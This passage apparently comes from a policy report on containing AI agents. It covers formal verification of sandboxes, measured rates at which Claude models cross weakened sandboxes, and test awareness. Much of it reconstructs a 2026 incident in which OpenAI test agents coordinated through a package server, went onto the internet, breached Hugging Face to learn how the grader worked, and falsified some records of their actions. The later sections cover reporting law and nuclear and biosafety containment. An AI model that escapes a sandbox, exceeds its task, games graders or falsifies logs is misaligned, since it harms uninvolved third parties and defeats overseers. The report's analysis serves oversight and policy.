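The theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but it is still possible to be right about a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. When they wrote, nobody had settled which program with five internal states wrote the most, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled this case with a machine-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

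A checker can also be useful without always reaching an answer. Suppose a company has 1,000 programs, ten of them dangerous, and a cautious checker that can prove 700 of the programs safe. If the company blocks the other 300, it stops all ten dangerous programs along with 290 harmless ones. Computability theory allows this. It fails the paper's definition of containment only because the definition requires every harmless program to be allowed to run. Total isolation fails for the same reason, and the paper's objection to isolation is that it would give up the benefits of the machine. The theorem therefore rules out containment without any loss of usefulness, and few engineers would have expected to achieve that.

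Barriers also change what has to be proved. HaltHarm is dangerous only because it has a harmful operation available, and step 2 of the proof assumes that an isolated program is harmless. A barrier is meant to remove that operation. If an agent cannot reach the live billing database, nobody has to predict whether it would delete the records. Developers instead have to show that the barrier blocks the route to the database. The barrier is a fairly small piece of software, which they could design to be easy to analyse.

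This helps support the first premise of the isolation argument, that the system can act only through a few intended channels. It gives much less support to the premise that the system can do no unacceptable harm through those channels. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even minimal communication with a superintelligence could not be guaranteed safe. Whether a message will lead its reader to do something disastrous depends on the reader and the rest of the world, so no one can determine it by analyzing the barrier.

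Time limits are a more technical way around the theorem. No method can determine in general whether a program will ever finish, but running it for an hour shows whether it finishes within an hour. If a switch stops every program after an hour, only what happens in that hour matters. This is less helpful in practice because an agent responds to what it finds in the world, and it would not encounter the same things in an isolated trial run.

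The theorem also rules out a test that regulators might want to use before release to certify that any given AI system would never cause harm, because such a test would do the same thing as the procedure Harm. Using an AI system instead of human inspectors would not help, since that system is also a program and has the same limits. Existing laws for frontier developers avoid the problem because they require risk assessments and safeguards rather than proof of future good behaviour.

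Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that mathematical proofs about software could not guarantee containment. Such proofs work for restricted programs with restricted inputs, such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take the whole state of the world as its input. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will prove a powerful AI system harmless, but a weaker reason to doubt proofs about a barrier around it, because a barrier can be a restricted program of this kind.

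### Proofs about the software in barriers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, with a computer checking each step of the proof. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones somebody tested.

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. A sandbox ultimately depends on this kind of core. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Each line of code therefore required about half a working day and 23 lines of proof, which is far too expensive for most software.

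AI has reduced the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this is one of the best uses for language models, because if a model makes something up, the proof checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately, so nobody needs to trust the model. This should be true even if the model writing the proof is the one the barrier is meant to contain, provided that somebody else writes the specification and controls the checker.

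Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude, its AI model, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, and took the libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. The total length of the proofs appears in the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

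OSS-Fuzz already tests these libraries by "fuzzing", which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), the project automatically turned the existing fuzzing tests into specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so even the fastest fuzzing could try only a negligible share of them. The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines. While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One bug, in libexpat, a library for reading a common file format, allowed certain inputs to make the program write beyond the memory set aside for them.

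The programs that form a barrier have to read whatever an agent sends them, and they often do so with libraries like these, which are not barriers themselves. A memory error in such a library can let an agent get through the barrier by sending an ordinary-looking file.

The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple chip design. Most servers use x86, which is harder to model. On 30 October the security firms Zellic and V12 announced what they believe is the first published machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux process that runs an x86 program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that verifying the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates source code into chip instructions. So proofs are getting closer to the software that frontier developers run, although nobody has yet verified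 a whole sandbox of the kind AI agents work in.

### What such proofs leave out

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. A library that never crashes can still send a file to the wrong user. A specification that covers what a program writes but not how long it takes leaves out some of Lampson's covert channels.

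Specifications can have gaps that experts overlook. In 2025 two companies set out to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. Gunton reports in an article on an Ethereum Foundation site that the work established strong security properties for parts of the system, but that people later found gaps beyond its known limitations. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

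The proof also describes only an idealised chip. A real one may have a design flaw or leak information in ways the idealised one does not. The proof does not cover an attacker with physical access to the machine either.

Configuration has caused more trouble in practice. During cybersecurity tests run with an outside partner, several Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four incidents. In each, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the model access to the open internet. InfoQ (2026) attributes the three that Anthropic found first to errors in how the test environments routed outgoing traffic. (The Hugging Face break-in was a separate incident involving OpenAI's agents.) A verified kernel would not have prevented the four incidents,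 because the software followed its settings and the settings were wrong. Engineers can check settings mathematically too, but only against a written policy, and someone still has to apply the checked settings to the right machines.

People also have to keep the software up to date. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%. Some of the rest may have been fixed without Anthropic hearing about it. Even so, AI seems to be finding flaws much faster than volunteers can repair them. A proof applies to one version of a program, so people must check it again after each repair, and it protects only those who install the version it covers.

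Suppose, for illustration, that a developer puts the chance of an unnoticed gap in its boundary at 1%, made up of 0.4% for software faults, 0.1% for hardware and 0.5% for configuration and staff. A perfect proof of all the software would lower the total to 0.6%, which is still six times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe. The developer would probably do better to spend any further money on checking its configuration.

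### How often models cross a weakened boundary

If some gaps in containment are inevitable, it matters what a model does when it comes across one. Anthropic tests this by putting its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counting the scenarios in which they use files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the latest results. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.2 but fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology.

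| Model | Scenarios in which it crossed the boundary |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to about 3% is large. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes it as a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests. The difference between the two newest models is probably due to chance, which could move a rate of 3.1% by about one percentage point in either direction even with 1,000 scenarios.

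These rates describe the model's inclinations and not the strength of any barrier, because the engineers had already weakened the one in this test. A low rate is valuable as a second line of defence, since a real escape requires both a gap and a model that uses it. But the second line wears thin with repetition. If a model crosses an open gap with probability *q* on each task, the chance of at least one crossing in *n* tasks is

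1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 3.1% per task, the chance of at least one failure is 27% after ten tasks and 96% after a hundred. At 39%, it is 99% after ten. This assumes that the tasks are independent and as tempting as the test scenarios, which were presumably more tempting than most real work. Still, a large company may give its agents thousands of tasks a day, so lowering the rate from 39% to 3% mainly gives its staff more time to find the gap in containment.

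Some gaps in tests are unintentional. Anthropic has disclosed that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1, an intermediate version, exploit a vulnerability in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident low severity.

In a different kind of test from the sandbox ones, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate, 21%, is higher than in the newest models' sandbox results, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. The model ignored the limits of its assignment but did not have to get past an engineered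 barrier, so the figure is better evidence about its obedience than about containment. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

### When a model suspects a test

Any of these rates could be misleading if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic therefore considers its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

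Models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested, so Anthropic also looks for signs of suspicion in their internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from a set of behavioural audits, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and this affected something it chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for doing little to estimate how much, and in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

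Simple arithmetic can at least put a limit on the effect. Let *q* be the crossing rate in the test, *s* the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, and *u* its crossing rate when it suspects nothing. Crossings by an unsuspecting model cannot outnumber all the crossings, so (1 − *s*) × *u* is at most *q*, and therefore

*u* ≤ *q* / (1 − *s*)

For a measured rate of 3.1%, the limit depends heavily on how often the model is suspicious:

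| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Highest possible rate when it does not |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 75% | 12.4% |
| 95% | 62% |

At 43% test awareness, the true rate could be almost twice the measured one, which is not very alarming, but at 95% the measurement is nearly worthless. It is unclear which row applies to the sandbox test, because the 43% comes from different audits and leaves out suspicions that had no visible effect. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing separate crossing rates for scenarios with and without signs of awareness, though the comparison would be imperfect because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most tempting.

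A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse, because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In the four incidents with the misconfigured network, Claude had been led to believe it was in a simulation, but the systems it broke into were real. A model that crossed boundaries only when it suspected a test would almost never do so in ordinary use, but it would be dangerous whenever it mistook real work for a test.

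Records of what models have already done avoid some of these problems, because nobody staged the mistakes in them. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and the people who designed the wider search already knew what the four incidents looked like.

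## The 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No person directed the attack. OpenAI had built barriers to keep the agents off the internet, and its staff had seen several signs that those barriers were failing. California also had a new law requiring developers to report serious incidents. Containment and standards of conduct might each have prevented or limited the harm.

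Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of the agents' messages and reasoning on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research the risks of advanced AI.

### How the attack unfolded

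The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards on its public products. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a more restricted form, and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage.

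Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. But agents could download software packages from a server inside OpenAI's network, and that server could reach the internet. On 8 July, agents found ways to leave messages for one another on the server and to reach the internet through it.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

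Wijk and colleagues conclude from later evidence that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first public statement that they broke in to get the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

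On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for the company's databases and internal messaging, and copied some private data to public pages. The agents used other people's accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data and told California legislators that it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

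Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably not allowed, but continued. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution.

Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion. It disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

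### What OpenAI knew beforehand

The agents had been misusing the package server for two months. During a training run on 12 May, one left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

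The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The company rebuilt it, closed the route the agents had used and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. They repaired the server, but the research model had already been through training in which agents used the server this way.

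The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who looked at it let the run continue. Stopping that run would not have been enough by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs. OpenAI would also have had to work out what the agents were doing and keep the tests off until it had fixed the problem. Measured from 8 July, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice the activity and then less than six hours to start stopping it, so the later delay looks like a failure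 of detection.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. It is now writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who can order a pause. These are standards of conduct for its own staff, and the on-call team seems to have had no rules this specific in June.

### Why the barriers failed

The barrier between the agents and the internet depended on the same package server as the barrier between one agent and another. When agents found weaknesses in the server, both barriers failed. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Lampson's transitivity rule is also meant to prevent this kind of failure, since the confined agents could call a server that was not itself confined.

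Some of the server's flaws were unknown to its maker, so installing patches promptly would not have fixed them. Other weaknesses came from how OpenAI had set up the server, such as having many of the research agents share a single credential. After the breach, OpenAI removed the package server from this research environment, initially blocked all outgoing connections, and required a stricter kind of sandbox. It could have taken these steps before July, but they would have made some research slower or impossible.

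OpenAI argues that its normal product safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software used in its coding product cut their tendency to break into outside infrastructure by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself and designed them after it knew what had happened. A 99% reduction also may not be enough at this scale. Seven attackers instead of 700 could still have done serious damage, and a single agent started the main message board.

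Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The breach gives that view limited support. OpenAI's barriers were much weaker than the air-gapped network in the draft SL5 standard, so their failure does not show that stronger barriers would also fail against these agents.

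Safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. A witness from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told California legislators that leading commercial models refused to process the data. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model with published weights instead. Like DJI's geofence, the safeguards could not distinguish users with a legitimate reason from others.

### Why the law did not require a report

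On 10 August, legislators questioned the state's emergency services office about the breach. Jonathan Snow, who runs the office's homeland security division, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53 (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The state knew about this breach and similar ones only because the companies chose to disclose them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said that the law seemed to leave "gaping holes" in what the state could find out.

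Snow did not say which part of the threshold the breach failed to meet. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report only four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| Kind of incident | How the breach compares |
|---|---|
| Interference with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No sign of harm on the scale the Act describes |
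| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Deception of the developer that subverts its controls or monitoring and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The breach partly fits the second kind. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the Act counts as possible sources of catastrophic risk. But the attack would also have had to put more than 50 people or $1 billion of property at risk. Stolen data could count, since property can be intangible, but it would have to be extraordinarily valuable.

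It is less clear whether the agents' deception met the fourth definition, and Snow testified before the main evidence of that deception came out. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, agents had succeeded in falsifying some of these records, always on a small scale. The Act excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion may not apply because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception.

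OpenAI reasonably responds that the agents were trying to fool automated graders, that there was little sign they tried to thwart human reviewers, and that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the two reports define a successful falsification differently. Even if the agents did subvert monitoring, someone would have to decide that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first.

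A duty to report the July breach would have added little, because OpenAI disclosed it two days after the alert and the Act allows 15 days. A duty to report the earlier warnings might have helped more. If the law had covered unauthorised internet access that hurt nobody, OpenAI would have had to report the May activity to the state by about 10 June, a month before the attack. The emergency services office could not have ordered the company to stop, but preparing the report might have alerted the leaders who later knew nothing about the message board.

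Writing a better threshold seems difficult. The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July, cites the breach as an example. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting duty excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could leave out the breach.

### Who investigated OpenAI

By early September, it was public that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating OpenAI over the breach. He did not need SB 53 to start the investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, notes that Bonta had helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. In return, the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety.

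Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, and the attorneys general told the company to preserve records about the research model and how the breach was discovered, according to City & State PA (2026). The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released". OpenAI had not released it, so a rule triggered by release would not have covered the breach.

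The researchers from METR and Redwood had far better access than the public, but on OpenAI's terms. They spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report.

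Wijk and colleagues disclose that they took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring companies from inviting outsiders in future. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected that a report OpenAI could edit in this way should not be called independent.

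That criticism goes too far as a judgement on the findings, some of which embarrassed OpenAI. The report's limited scope is a bigger problem, because the report is good evidence about what the agents did but contains very little about whether the company behaved responsibly. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that it remained an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". Almost everything public about the May sighting and the decision on 27 June comes from OpenAI. The company deserves some credit for publishing facts that reflect badly on it, but it alone chose which facts to publish.

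### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, broke into other people's systems. Reading about the breach led Anthropic to search its test records, where it found the first three of its incidents involving a misconfigured network. At the August hearing, Anthropic's witness stressed that Claude had not escaped from a sandbox. One of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but does not require it.

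Snow told the hearing that Meta's systems had also gained unauthorised access to real businesses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

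More than one company had incidents of this kind, but the Hugging Face breach stands out because it involved many agents, which had to defeat working barriers. The causes also differed, in that better settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but not OpenAI's.

### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes that the earlier bill would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". At least one of those pathways looks doubtful. The digest in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* shows that SB 1047 would have barred developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, unless they used them only for training or "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI was carrying out an evaluation, so Wiener would have to argue that running it with reduced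 safeguards was unreasonable.

The bill's yearly outside audits are a better argument for Wiener's view. An auditor would probably not have found the unknown flaws in the package server, but might well have asked why so many agents shared one credential and one route towards the internet. The bill's "kill switch" would have added less, because OpenAI was already able to stop the run on 27 June and decided not to.

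A spokesperson for the state's emergency services office defended the narrower law, telling Mission Local that the Act was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. This is a weak defence here, because the legislature could sensibly exclude ordinary security problems, such as stolen laptops, and still require reports of cases like these. Snow himself described them as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into uninvolved companies' live systems on their own. He also said that the office was reviewing the thresholds.

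### The argument over "rogue AI"

Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. The article, published on the legal site Lawfare eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, rejects the idea that the main lesson is about AI going rogue.

Much of what emerged in August supports this. In its first statement, OpenAI emphasized the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and did not mention the May sighting or the June alert. People had set impossible tasks, reduced the safeguards, connected the sandboxes to a shared server and let a suspicious run continue. A regulator who focused on the models' power could miss all of these decisions, but ordinary rules about security and incident response can cover them. The agents were also pursuing a good test score, in a distorted way, rather than an ambition of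 their own.

But ordinary negligence does not explain everything in the August reports. Hundreds of agents that should have been isolated divided up the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to gather access and credentials for the group. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Klonick wrote before any of this evidence was available. The company's carelessness and the agents' abilities both contributed to the breach, so a regulator has reason to address both.

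### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, as described in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. OpenAI would define such an incident as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

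That definition would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It might have covered some of the activity in May, when agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials. It would probably not have covered the alert on 27 June, one of the clearest warnings OpenAI had, because the server the agents had taken over by then belonged to OpenAI, not a third party. A duty to monitor would not have helped on that date either, because the monitoring had already worked.

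Critics suspected that OpenAI had another motive for requesting regulation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the technology executive Darren Kimura points out that large companies can absorb the cost of new rules more easily than their competitors can. OpenAI reported such costs itself, saying that its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

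How much the proposal would protect OpenAI from competition depends on which companies it covers. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers, and extending those would not burden a start-up. The duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to report a break-in. Compulsory security measures would be a heavier burden for a small developer, though its agents could do just as much damage if they escaped. OpenAI's motives may well be mixed, since it had opposed the law and was now under scrutiny, but they do not determine whether the change would be good.

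As well as monitoring and reporting, OpenAI wants the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting round a company's internal controls. Developers would then have a legal duty to contain their models and could no longer decide for themselves how strong the barriers should be.

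## Laws that require containment

If California grants OpenAI's request, it will apply to AI an approach governments have long used for nuclear reactors and biological laboratories. Such a law is still a standard of conduct, but the conduct it requires is building and maintaining a barrier and letting someone else check it.

### The rules for reactor buildings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American power reactors. Its licensing rules, published online as the *Part Index*, include general design criteria dating from 1971. Criterion 16 requires each plant to have "an essentially leak-tight barrier against the uncontrolled release of radioactivity", which must hold for as long as an accident requires.

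That sentence would be hard to enforce by itself, because lawyers could dispute what "essentially" means. Other criteria make it specific by requiring the containment building to withstand the heat and pressure that follow any loss of cooling water, up to a complete break in the largest pipe, with a margin for gaps in the engineers' knowledge.

Every pipe through the wall is a possible way out, so the criteria set requirements for each kind of pipe. A pipe that opens into the air inside the building normally needs two valves, one on each side of the wall, and each must either stay locked shut or close automatically. If an automatic valve on the outside loses power, it must move to whichever position is safer. In effect, the regulator requires a complete list of the channels through the wall, which any form of containment needs.

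The criteria also require important safety systems to keep working after any single failure, and several breakdowns with the same cause count as a single failure. An equivalent rule for AI might have exposed the weakness in OpenAI's test environment, where two barriers depended on one package server.

According to an NRC technical report, containment "need not be absolute", and even structures described as leak-tight leak a finite amount. The regulator must therefore make sure that someone measures the leakage. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires leak tests as a condition of a water-cooled power reactor's operating licence, both before the reactor starts up and periodically afterwards. The building must be designed so that staff can run these tests at the full pressure it is meant to withstand.

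Inspectors work at the plant. The operator must give them a free office and "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of its own employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The operator must tell the NRC within eight hours if the plant's main safety barriers are seriously degraded, whether or not anyone is hurt. The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence for breaking the rules, and a wilful violation can be a crime.

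AI has nothing comparable. Even the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach had access only on OpenAI's terms.

### Releases at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the walls of the containment building held. A later edition from the NRC adds that the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable health effects. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 had no American-style containment building. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* attributes 28 deaths within weeks to acute radiation sickness and says that fallout probably caused a significant share of later thyroid cancers in people exposed as children.

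The table compares two kinds of radioactive material. Noble gases disperse quickly and hardly react with anything, while iodine-131 collects in the thyroid. A petabecquerel (PBq) is a million billion atomic decays per second.

| Accident | Noble gases released | Iodine-131 released |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | About 370 PBq | About 0.0006 PBq |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 6,500 PBq of xenon-133 | About 1,760 PBq (50–60% of the core's iodine-131) |
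| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | 7,300 PBq of xenon-133 | 120 PBq (about 2%) |

The Chernobyl figures come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022), and the Fukushima figures come from *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires*, a table by ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority. The noble gas estimate for Three Mile Island comes from the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*. The iodine figure is converted from an estimate of 13 to 17 curies by the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident.

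Chernobyl released about 18 times as much noble gas as Three Mile Island, but roughly three million times as much iodine. Three Mile Island's containment building explains only part of that difference. Chernobyl's core also exploded and burned for days, whereas much of the iodine at Three Mile Island dissolved in water. Fukushima's three damaged reactors had containment, but most of the xenon and about 2% of the iodine still escaped. A damaged containment building can therefore still be useful. This is much less true of a sandbox once an agent has found a way through it.

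Even the gas that escaped at Three Mile Island got out without breaching the containment wall. It had built up in a tank in a neighbouring building and leaked from compressors when operators tried to move it. Filters caught most of the other radioactive material but not the noble gases. The gas escaped through equipment that was connected for a legitimate reason, as OpenAI's package server was.

Criterion 16 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 50* in August 2026, but the NRC is becoming more flexible in general. A new licensing route for reactors of any technology took effect on 29 April, and applicants can choose whether to use it, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. On 1 July, the NRC (2026) also proposed making its rules for nearly every stage of a plant's life more "performance-based". It can rely on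 measured performance partly because it has decades of operating records.

### Biological laboratories

The rules for genetic engineering began in 1974, when a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until they knew more about the dangers. Scientists agreed to stop, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar to work out how to resume. Their main proposal was to match containment to the estimated risk, so they sorted experiments into four risk levels and recommended barriers for each. Some barriers were physical, such as keeping laboratories at low air pressure so that air flows in when a door opens. Others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

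The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, turned these proposals into guidelines in 1976. They are a condition of funding, not a general law. An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must follow them in all its gene-splicing work or risk losing the money. Private companies without NIH funding don't have to follow them, but many do.

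American laboratories now use four biosafety levels. The manual that defines them is advisory but detailed enough for an inspector to check a room against it.

| Level | Example of a microbe | Typical barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | A door and a sink for washing hands |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Safety cabinets for work that could create infectious droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Two self-closing doors, air that always flows inwards |
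| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, filtered exhaust air, treatment of all waste |

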